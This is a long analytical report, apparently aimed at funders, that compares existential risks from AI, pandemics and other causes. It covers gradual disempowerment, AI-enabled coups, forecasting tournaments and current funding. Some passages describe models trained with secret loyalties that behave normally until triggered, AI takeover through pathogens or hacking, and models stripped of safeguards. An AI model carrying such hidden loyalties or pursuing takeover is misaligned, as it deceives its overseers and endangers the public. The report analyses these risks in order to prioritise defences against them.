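Job loss has been gradual so far, but it could speed up suddenly. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If one job in 11 were lost evenly over ten years, about 0.9% of workers would be affected each year. If employers held most of those layoffs for a two-year recession, about 4.5% would be affected each year, on top of the recession's ordinary layoffs.

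Wages might also fall with little warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) includes a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the work that remains. Wages then collapse before AI has taken over every task, because too many people compete for too little work. A government that waited for wages to fall would then have little time to act.

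Karnofsky's second reason, that the damage would be less extreme, is right about unemployment so far. About a quarter of American workers had no job at the worst of the Great Depression, and the country recovered. But those workers could still vote, and employers and the army later needed them. A funder cannot use labour statistics from 2026 to predict what would happen if nobody ever needed workers again.

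Some parts of this problem are more neglected than others. Banks, universities, governments and insurers now measure AI's effect on jobs, so another employment survey would add little. Far fewer people work on how citizens could keep political power without economic power, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for this.

### From losing work to losing leverage

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well. They think this is partly because people deliberately control these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because none of the systems can run without people.

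In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies pay people because they need their work, and they make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has reasons to educate the population and avoid provoking it too far. Culture is limited in a similar way, because an ideology that ruins its followers usually disappears with them.

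The argument continues that AI removes this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, there may be little other work to move to. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers and officials falls behind its rivals.

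AI would also help organizations act on harmful incentives more effectively. A social media company that earns money from attention already has a reason to make its product addictive, and better AI would help it do so. Losses in one area then spread to others. Companies that no longer need workers would have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising, which could win them laws that let them replace people faster.

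Life might be comfortable for a long time, during a stage Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably meet their basic needs because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy. By then, strikes would be useless because nobody would need human labour, and automated police could stop a revolt before it started. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the loss of power to be permanent and think it could end in extinction.

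In this argument, people as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. This report therefore discusses gradual disempowerment under mass unemployment rather than unaligned superintelligence. For the same reason, research on aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it.

### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people would notice and stop this. They would still have votes when the layoffs began, and a majority facing permanent unemployment would be a powerful political force. Kulveit and colleagues reply that any company or country that held back alone would be at a disadvantage. If one country restricted AI, the countries whose citizens had the least power might end up with the strongest economies. This is a good argument that restrictions need international agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement is impossible,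 particularly if people in every country face the same threat.

Governments could respond to mass unemployment by taxing the profits from AI and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Rentier states can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they face less pressure to give people a say because they collect little tax.

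Norway complicates this comparison. It became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. That suggests a country could protect its citizens by settling who owns and controls AI while it still needs their labour. But Norway still needs human workers, soldiers and officials, so it can't show how institutions would function without them.

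People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. But the aristocrats did not starve, so the example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

A more promising answer is to give everyone an AI adviser that is loyal to them. It could read a 900-page bill, explain how the bill would weaken voters, and help them organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among possible remedies. The advisers would have to be about as capable as the systems companies and governments use, and people would have to act on the advice while they still had some leverage.

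*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the argument alongside a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because mass layoffs could bring strikes, hostile governments or a financial crisis, any of which might halt data center construction for years.

### How large the risk might be

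No survey or model establishes the probability. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who believes there is an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually cedes control to artificial general intelligence and dies out as a result. That is one person's judgment, and it depends on most of the objections above being wrong.

A funder can estimate the risk to 2100 by multiplying three probabilities: that AI replaces nearly all human labour without first taking over, that people then lose control of their institutions, and that the loss is permanent. A sceptical funder might choose 20%, 5% and 10%, which gives 0.1%. A worried one might choose 40%, 40% and 50%, which gives 8%. The worried funder couldn't put the first probability much above 40%, because they already give a 50% chance to catastrophe from superintelligence.

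With the worried funder's 8% for gradual disempowerment added to the earlier figures for pandemics, cyber attacks and autonomous weapons, the four other risks total about 12%. That is within the LessWrong post's 10–20% range, but two-thirds of it comes from gradual disempowerment.

Delay would also help with much of this risk, because it would give governments time to settle questions of ownership and political rights while workers still had leverage. A grant that slows the development of superintelligence could therefore reduce two of the five risks.

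### Coups that need only a few people

A person or small group could also deliberately use AI that obeys them to seize lasting, unaccountable power. This would be an AI-enabled human takeover, which the usual list of AI risks (pandemics, weapons, unemployment and cyber attacks) leaves out.

Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even a successful plotter needs officials to collect taxes, police to make arrests and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn someone.

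Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's jobs. A leader who controlled the AI systems would then need very little other help. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and other AI systems could replace the planners, administrators and spies.

They describe three ways this could happen. In the simplest, open loyalty, a head of government replaces officials and military officers with AI systems that answer only to the leader. Existing laws may not forbid this, since officials are supposed to follow lawful orders and the laws weren't written for an army that never questions its orders.

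The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users, and the model would behave normally until it was time to act for that person. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on. A government might then buy the later models for its army without knowing whom they would obey.

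The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, one company could pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few of its executives might be the only people able to use its best model. They could set millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Competition makes this less likely, since rivals with similar systems could expose or resist an attempt to seize power.

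An outsider trying to seize a country would need AI systems that could run it and a robot army large enough to hold it. Today's AI systems couldn't run a country, and no government has such an army. An elected leader needs less, because the leader already commands the army lawfully and only has to remove the people who might refuse an illegal order. Such a coup could start with purchases that looked like ordinary cost-cutting.

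A dictatorship sustained by AI would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, allies deserted them or foreign armies invaded. AI could weaken the first two limits by enforcing a ruler's instructions after their death and by replacing the allies they depend on. But a human ruler would probably want other people alive, so the expected death toll is much lower than for an AI takeover.

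### Why alignment doesn't remove this risk

If an AI system's makers intend a coup, an aligned system will help them carry it out. Solving alignment would even remove a deterrent, because plotters who feared that the AI had goals of its own would hesitate to give it an army.

Developers could train systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. This would stop an ordinary user, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. Versions of models without the usual safeguards already exist. For example, participants in the biology trial described earlier used chatbots with the safety filters off.

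Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want checks on the people in charge as well as on the AI. Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties in AI models. Companies could secure their models against tampering and give several independent groups access to the most powerful ones, so that no small group has sole access. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier. Some of this would also protect against unaligned superintelligence, since methods for finding planted loyalties might also find unintended goals.

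A human takeover could turn into an AI takeover. A plotter who had replaced officials and soldiers with AI would have few people left to check what the AI was doing. The AI would already control the army if its goals turned out to differ from the plotter's.

### A ranking with only five entries

Leaving out human takeover exaggerates how far unaligned superintelligence exceeds the other risks. The worried funder sees an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence and a 30% chance that it is aligned if built, which makes aligned superintelligence 24% likely. If a small group permanently seized power in a tenth of those cases, the risk would be 2.4%. That is close to the funder's 3% for pandemics and over three times the total for cyber attacks and autonomous weapons.

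The omission matters more to the hopeful funder, who puts the chance of superintelligence at 50% and the chance that it is aligned at 70%, which makes aligned superintelligence 35% likely. If a tenth of those cases ended in a human takeover, the risk would be 3.5%, nearly half of the 7.5% this funder gives to unaligned superintelligence. If a quarter did, the risk would be about 8.8%, and unaligned superintelligence would top a five-entry ranking only because the ranking left out human takeover, the larger risk.

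It also overstates the value of alignment research. Suppose that research cut the worried funder's chance of misalignment from 70% to 60%. The risk from unaligned superintelligence would fall by 7.2 percentage points, from 50.4% to 43.2%. But the chance of aligned superintelligence would rise from 24% to 32%, and if a tenth of those cases still led to a human takeover, that risk would rise from 2.4% to 3.2%. The net reduction in risk would then be 6.4 points. If half of those cases led to a takeover, it would be only 3.2 points, less than half of the 7.2-point fall.

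Alignment research is worth funding whichever of these numbers is right. How the numbers affect the case for other grants depends on how those grants would reduce risk. An agreement to stop everyone from building superintelligence would reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human takeover. A plan that slowed the race by putting all advanced AI in one government project might reduce the risk of AI takeover but give a few officials the exclusive access that a coup would need.

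## Comparing forecasts and combining the risks

The worried and hopeful funders are invented, and so are most of their numbers. Real forecasts are most useful for ranking risks when the same people have estimated several risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If a funder takes an AI estimate from a pessimistic forecaster and a pandemic estimate from an optimistic one, the difference between the estimates will partly reflect the forecasters' temperaments.

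Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), covering roughly the hundred years to 2120. The largest organized attempt to estimate these risks is the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022 and could win money for being accurate and persuasive. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to two years away. The other 80 were experts on one of the risks or on existential risk in general. Hadshar wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, and Williams wrote up the biology results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

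In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years. The tournament figures below are medians.

| Who and when | Outcome and period | AI | Engineered pathogens | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 1% |
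| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 20% |

AI ranks above engineered pathogens in every row. Participants at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks also ranked it higher, giving AI a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and engineered pandemics 2%. The risk from AI is about three times the risk from engineered pathogens in Ord's estimates and the experts' extinction forecasts, but 38 times in the superforecasters' extinction forecasts.

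Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, 7 of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. The experts' rows also combine forecasts from different people, with AI experts supplying the AI figures and biology experts the pathogen figures. Only seven biology experts answered the pathogen questions after the tournament. The organizers kept those questions out of the main discussion for fear of generating dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer.

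In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved far. He thought that nuclear risk had gone up and climate risk had gone down, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. Part of the good news about AI was that language models are not inherently agents, so the classic picture of a machine pursuing a goal didn't directly apply to them. That is less reassuring now that companies turn language models into agents, about 700 of which joined the July attack on Hugging Face.

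Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even this surprisingly precise for such a topic. Errors of that size could reverse the ranking. If AI is really 3.3% and pandemics 10%, pandemics are three times as likely. If the errors go the other way, AI is 30% and pandemics 1.1%, making AI 27 times as likely. Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that both risks are far lower than Ord thinks. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower than Ord's.

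### Catastrophe and extinction give different rankings

Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Two funders could therefore rely on the same forecasters and start with different causes, if one wants to prevent mass death and the other wants to prevent extinction.

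Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely the forecasters think a catastrophe is to cause extinction. For superforecasters, the result is 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear war and just over 1% for engineered pathogens. For biology experts, it is 33% for engineered pathogens. The two groups differ by a factor of about 4 on the probability that an engineered pathogen will kill a tenth of humanity, and by a factor of about 27 on the probability that such a catastrophe would cause extinction.

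The tournament's extinction forecasts also leave out any AI takeover that spares more than 5,000 people. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, the experts' 3% chance of extinction implies a 12% chance of takeover, close to Ord's 10%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 1.5%. The pandemic figures need a similar correction for a collapse that some people survive but never recover from, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

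### How the 2022 forecasts have aged

The forecasters badly underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three others on standard tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

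The superforecasters' other answers suggest that they would still have been less worried than the experts if they had expected faster progress. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what advanced AI would do. Some participants argued, for example, that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the effort of killing them.

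The tournament also tried to identify the more reliable forecasters by testing how well each one predicted other people's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. But the superforecasters did better on this test mainly because they predicted one another well, and they are a small group who had often discussed forecasts together. After 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that extended the current trend.

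Who took part probably influenced the results too. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out. They also discussed a survey in which members of the public gave risk estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds (such as "1 in 1,000") than when asked for percentages. An institute employee expected this effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants.

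The forecasts are therefore better evidence that AI ranks above engineered pathogens than of how large either risk is. Most of the participants also seem to have thought AI deserved more money. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe. At the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share of an imaginary $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything. Hadshar suggests the answers may differ because superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time.

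### How much of "AI risk" is unaligned superintelligence

A forecast for "AI" may cover more than a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Even the scope of Ord's "unaligned AI" category is unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that his book mostly discusses AI systems seizing control, but also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, and doesn't say whether his 10% estimate includes them. If it does, some of the 10% belongs under AI-enabled human takeover or gradual disempowerment.

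Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to divide AI risk into its parts. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several explanations was:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly became able to dominate the world.
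- Training accidentally produced many AI systems that sought influence, and people lost control of them.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence over the future.
- AI made a war between humans worse.
- People deliberately misused AI.
- Something else happened.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. If the total existential risk from AI is estimated at 10%, the risk from misaligned AI would be about 5%. The risk from unaligned superintelligence might be lower, because the scenario about easily measured goals resembles gradual disempowerment.

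A 2023 essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reaches a similar split by another method. It assumes somebody builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, and estimates a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance through other routes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. The essay starts from public forecasts of whether the world's population will fall by at least a tenth, so it probably undercounts takeovers in which few people die.

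Neither result should carry much weight. Respondents to the 2020 survey rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The survey also took place two years before ChatGPT was released. Still, both results give a funder reason to check which risks an estimate for "AI" includes before comparing it with estimates for other risks. If half of Ord's 10% comes from something other than unaligned superintelligence, the remaining risk is 1.5 times his estimate for pandemics, rather than three times.

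### Multiplying the chances of survival

Suppose the risks are independent, so that whether one of them occurs tells you nothing about the others. Humanity then keeps its prospects only if it gets through all of them, and the chance of that is a product:

survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

Each r is the chance that a particular cause would end humanity's prospects if nothing else did so first. One risk can therefore be 90% and another 20% without the combined risk exceeding 100%.

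Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30, and from a group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dictatorships at 1 in 50. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk gives about an 82% chance of surviving them all, so the total risk is about 18%. Adding the risks gives 19%. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

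The difference between adding and multiplying is small there because most of the risks are small. It becomes large when one risk is very high. If a funder cuts a risk r by some fraction f, the chance of surviving that risk rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. Dividing the new figure by the old one shows that overall survival is multiplied by

1 + f × r/(1 − r)

The gain is therefore proportional to r/(1 − r), the odds of the catastrophe. At 50% the odds are 1, at 20% they are 0.25, and at 90% they are 9.

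A funder who puts unaligned superintelligence at 90% and the other four risks together at 20% would put the chance of surviving everything at 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Cutting the first risk by a tenth, to 81%, raises survival to 0.19 × 0.8, or 15.2%. Cutting the other risks by a tenth, to 18%, raises it only to 0.1 × 0.82, or 8.2%. The first gain is 7.2 percentage points and the second is 0.2, a ratio of 36 to 1, although the first risk is only 4.5 times as large. The ratio is so high because, on this funder's estimates, superintelligence would usually destroy humanity's prospects even if someone prevented a pandemic.

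If the risk from superintelligence is 25% and the risk from other AI threats is 10%, the odds are 1/3 and 1/9, so cutting the superintelligence risk by a tenth is worth three times as much as cutting the other risk by a tenth. If the risks are instead 1% and 3%, the ratio is about 1 to 3, and the other threats take priority.

Ord discusses this effect in an appendix to *The Precipice* and notes that it makes little difference when all the risks are close to zero. It makes little difference even with his own numbers, where the risk from AI is 3 times the risk from engineered pandemics and the odds are 3.2 times as high.

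For someone with the views in the LessWrong post, a comparison of odds depends almost entirely on the exact probability given to unaligned superintelligence. With the other four risks at 20%, raising that probability from 90% to 99% changes the odds ratio from 36 to 1 to almost 400 to 1, though few people could defend choosing one probability over the other. The post's near-certainty is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Reading it as an unconditional 95% gives a ratio of 76 to 1. If the chance that somebody builds superintelligence is 80%, the risk falls to 76% and the ratio to below 13 to 1. The misreading therefore inflates the odds ratio sixfold, but it would inflate a ratio of plain probabilities by only a quarter.

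### Cutting each risk by the same number of points

Comparing equal fractional cuts in each risk may also be unfair, because they probably don't cost the same. Cutting a 90% risk by a tenth nearly doubles the chance of surviving it, from 10% to 19%, while cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance from 80% to 82%.

If the same money instead removes one percentage point from either risk, the gain in overall survival is proportional to 1/(1 − r). Reducing the larger risk then has much less of an advantage.

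| Superintelligence and the other risks | Value ratio if each falls by a tenth | Value ratio if each falls by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 36 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 25% and 10% | 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1% and 3% | 1 to 3 | about 1 to 1 |

The middle row is closest to what a moderately worried person might believe. There, the case for concentration almost disappears if funding cuts each risk by the same number of percentage points. A funder with estimates of 25% and 10% would need some evidence that money removes more of the superintelligence risk before giving it most of the budget. With estimates of 90% and 20%, superintelligence keeps its advantage either way, unless its risk is more than eight times as hard to reduce by a percentage point.

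Reducing the risk from one cause by a percentage point can reduce total existential risk by much less. In the example with a 90% risk from superintelligence and a 20% risk from everything else, cutting the other risks by one point raises the overall chance of survival by only a tenth of a point, because superintelligence would still cause a catastrophe in nine out of ten of the cases where another was prevented. Bostrom's rule is to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so a grantmaker who follows it would compare grants by their effect on total risk.

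### When the same worlds are dangerous in several ways

The multiplication rule assumes that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. A world in which governments distrust one another might both rush AI and restart biological weapons programmes. Suppose half of all possible futures are reckless, with an 80% risk from AI and an 18% risk from pandemics, while the other half are careful, with risks of 20% and 2%. The average risks are 50% and 10%. If the risks were independent, eliminating the AI risk would be worth nine times as much as eliminating the pandemic risk. Working through the two halves separately gives about 16 times. Pandemics in this example mostly strike worlds that AI would have ruined anyway, so preventing them helps less often.

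This kind of clustering moves the ranking further toward the larger risk and makes work on the shared cause more attractive. For example, an agreement that reduced distrust between the United States and China could lower several risks at once, and a funder who assesses each risk separately would miss most of its value.

When two outcomes can't both happen, their probabilities should be added. For example, a world can't be taken over both by an unaligned superintelligence and by a small group using an aligned one. The worried funder gives the first a 50.4% chance and the second a 2.4% chance, so the chance of one or the other is 52.8%. The multiplication rule would give 51.6%. The error is small, but a funder should still work out which risks can happen together before combining them.

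### Pathogens and hacking as routes to takeover

In 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants that year. One reason it gives for urgency is that AI systems may themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. A defence against pathogens can therefore reduce both biological risk and the risk of AI takeover, although a takeover that uses a pathogen counts only once when the two risks are combined.

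Forecasters may not have kept the categories of risk separate. Williams suggests that the biology experts could have been thinking of routes that the tournament's more detailed questions didn't cover, such as an AI intentionally releasing a pathogen. If so, adding their 1% for engineered pathogens to the AI experts' 3% counts some takeovers twice. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* avoids this by assigning mixed cases to loss of control. For example, it counts a nuclear war caused by a power-seeking AI as an AI catastrophe.

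Counting the benefit under both headings can greatly change a grant's value. Suppose the worried funder, who puts the risk from superintelligence at 50% and the risk from other engineered pandemics at 3%, pays for better air filtration and faster outbreak detection. Suppose this work would stop one deadly pathogen in ten, whoever released it, that a fifth of AI takeovers would depend on a pathogen, and that an AI system whose pathogen failed would succeed by another method half the time. The risk from superintelligence then falls from 50% to 49.5%, and the pandemic risk from 3% to 2.7%. The lower takeover risk raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.5 percentage points, and the lower pandemic risk raises it by 0.15. More than three-quarters of the benefit therefore comes from reducing takeover risk, even though the grant was nominally for preventing pandemics.

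Shared routes therefore raise the priority of biosecurity and cybersecurity, especially for the people who fear superintelligence most. For the hopeful funder, whose estimate is 7.5%, the same work would add only 0.07 points by preventing takeovers.

The weak assumption is that the AI would fail half the time if it could not use its pathogen. If a superintelligence took over another way 95% of the time, the gain from preventing takeovers would fall from about 0.5 points to 0.05. Defences probably matter more against systems only somewhat more capable than people, which might have only one workable plan.

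The type of defence also matters. Ord favors metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can detect unknown pathogens, along with cleaner indoor air and germ-killing ultraviolet light. These defences work against both new and familiar pathogens and require little effort from the public. They would also be an obstacle to an AI that designed its own pathogen, whereas a rule that stops a chatbot from advising terrorists would not protect against an AI system acting on its own plan.

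### If superintelligence arrives early

An aligned superintelligence could also end the other risks. It might design vaccines within days, find and fix the flaws that hackers use, and help governments detect secret weapons programmes. The other risks would then matter mainly in the period before it arrived.

If a risk is the same every year, the chance that it strikes at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − annual risk)ⁿ. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* inverts this formula to convert the tournament's forecasts into annual risks. Ord's estimates for all risks except AI combine to about 8.7% over a hundred years, or 0.09% a year. If we round that to 0.1%, the risk is 0.5% over the next 5 years and 7.1% over the 74 years to 2100.

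The date superintelligence arrives strongly affects how the risks compare. Suppose unaligned superintelligence carries a 25% risk. If superintelligence arrives in 2100, there are 74 years in which the other risks could occur, and cutting the superintelligence risk by a tenth is worth about 4 times as much as cutting the others by a tenth. If it arrives in five years and an aligned system ends the other risks, the ratio is about 66 to 1. Early arrival also leaves less time to solve alignment, which would raise the risk above 25% and increase the ratio further.

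Some of the other dangers might never appear if superintelligence arrives soon. If superintelligence is five years away and mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away, superintelligence would come first, and a defence that takes a decade to build would be finished too late to matter. Gradual disempowerment also takes time, so it might not happen either.

But aligned superintelligence might not end the other risks. The people controlling it could use it to build weapons or seize power, and governments might not share it. If it has only an even chance of ending the other risks, their average risk is 3.8%, and the ratio falls from 66:1 to about 8:1. Most of the effect of early arrival therefore depends on being nearly sure that an aligned system would make everyone safe.

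Delay has the opposite effect because it prolongs exposure to other existential risks. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about 1% of other existential risk. To reduce total existential risk, the delay has to lower the risk from unaligned superintelligence from 50% to below 49.5% on the worried funder's estimate, or from 7.5% to below 6.6% on the hopeful funder's. Ten more years of alignment research could plausibly achieve either reduction.

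If the other risks came to 1% a year, a ten-year delay would add a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. For the delay to lower the total risk, the worried funder would need the risk from superintelligence to fall below 44.7%. For the hopeful funder, the delay would raise the total risk even if it eliminated the 7.5% risk from superintelligence. An annual risk of 1% would mean a 52% chance of catastrophe by 2100, far more than Ord or either group in the tournament expected. The calculation also leaves out anything people might do with the extra years to reduce the other risks, so it probably makes delay look worse than it is. A funder who succeeded in delaying superintelligence for decades would still have good reason to spend more on pandemics afterwards than before.

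## What extra money can do against each risk

The 36-to-1 ratio in the earlier example leaves out the cost of cutting each risk by a tenth. Suppose it cost $50 billion to remove a tenth of the superintelligence risk and $1 billion to remove a tenth of the other four risks. Even someone who put superintelligence at 90% would then expect the money to do more good against the other four.

A grantmaker also needs to know how much the next reduction in risk would cost, which can differ greatly from the average cost so far. Suppose funders have spent $100 million on a risk and lowered it by one percentage point, an average of 0.01 points per million dollars. If they funded the best projects first, another million might lower the risk by only 0.002 points. A new funder who relied on the average would then expect five times the actual reduction.

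The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that each evaluator specifies a "marginal utility function" for every application, which describes how much good additional money would do as the grant grows. An evaluator can therefore rate a project's first $100,000 as very valuable and its second million as almost worthless.

### What funders already spend

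The largest funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
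| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

Its AI commitments in August 2026 came to $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity commitments have grown about as fast, so the AI total has stayed at five to seven times the biosecurity total.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is newer to this work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cyber security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion within a year, but this is spread across several programmes, and much of it is not for AI safety. One programme, introduced in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), puts over $125 million into scientific datasets for medicine.

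The other funders are smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a total of $19.86 million for that year. The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, and its estimates for 2026 are $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The Hewlett Foundation's initiative on security and emerging technology averages $20 million a year, on top of $20 million in exploratory grants, and also covers biotechnology and quantum computing.

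Governments spend far more than philanthropists on pandemics and cyber security. In fiscal 2024 the US Congress gave about $1.8 billion to BARDA and Project BioShield, two programmes that develop and buy drugs and vaccines for health emergencies. For fiscal 2025 the White House requested about $13 billion for cyber security at civilian agencies. Much of this money has little to do with existential risk, since BioShield buys treatments for known threats such as anthrax, and the agencies mostly protect their own networks.

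AI companies' spending is harder to count. Zaremba says they invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure. Their joint contribution to outside research is small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in 2023. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone pledged about a hundred times as much for AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services. OpenAI sells such tools, so the pledge probably costs it less than giving $1 billion in cash would.

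### How much of the AI money is for superintelligence

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argued that AI safety was badly underfunded, because philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change ($9–15 billion in 2023). If climate giving has stayed about the same, Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2026 alone have since cut the ratio to 15 to 1 or less.

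"AI safety" covers much work that is only indirectly connected to superintelligence. Coefficient Giving's list of successes includes Cybench, a test of AI hacking skill; LAB-Bench, a test of biological knowledge; and a start-up that checks AI-written computer code. People use what these grants produced, but that use doesn't measure any change in existential risk. The OpenAI Foundation's work on model safety similarly starts with independent testing and industry standards.

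*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* would also exclude most of the rest. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, meaning safeguards that still hold if a model tries to subvert them. The LessWrong post considers control insufficient for superintelligence and says its founders openly agree. Of the large recent grants, the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, comes closest to what the post calls for.

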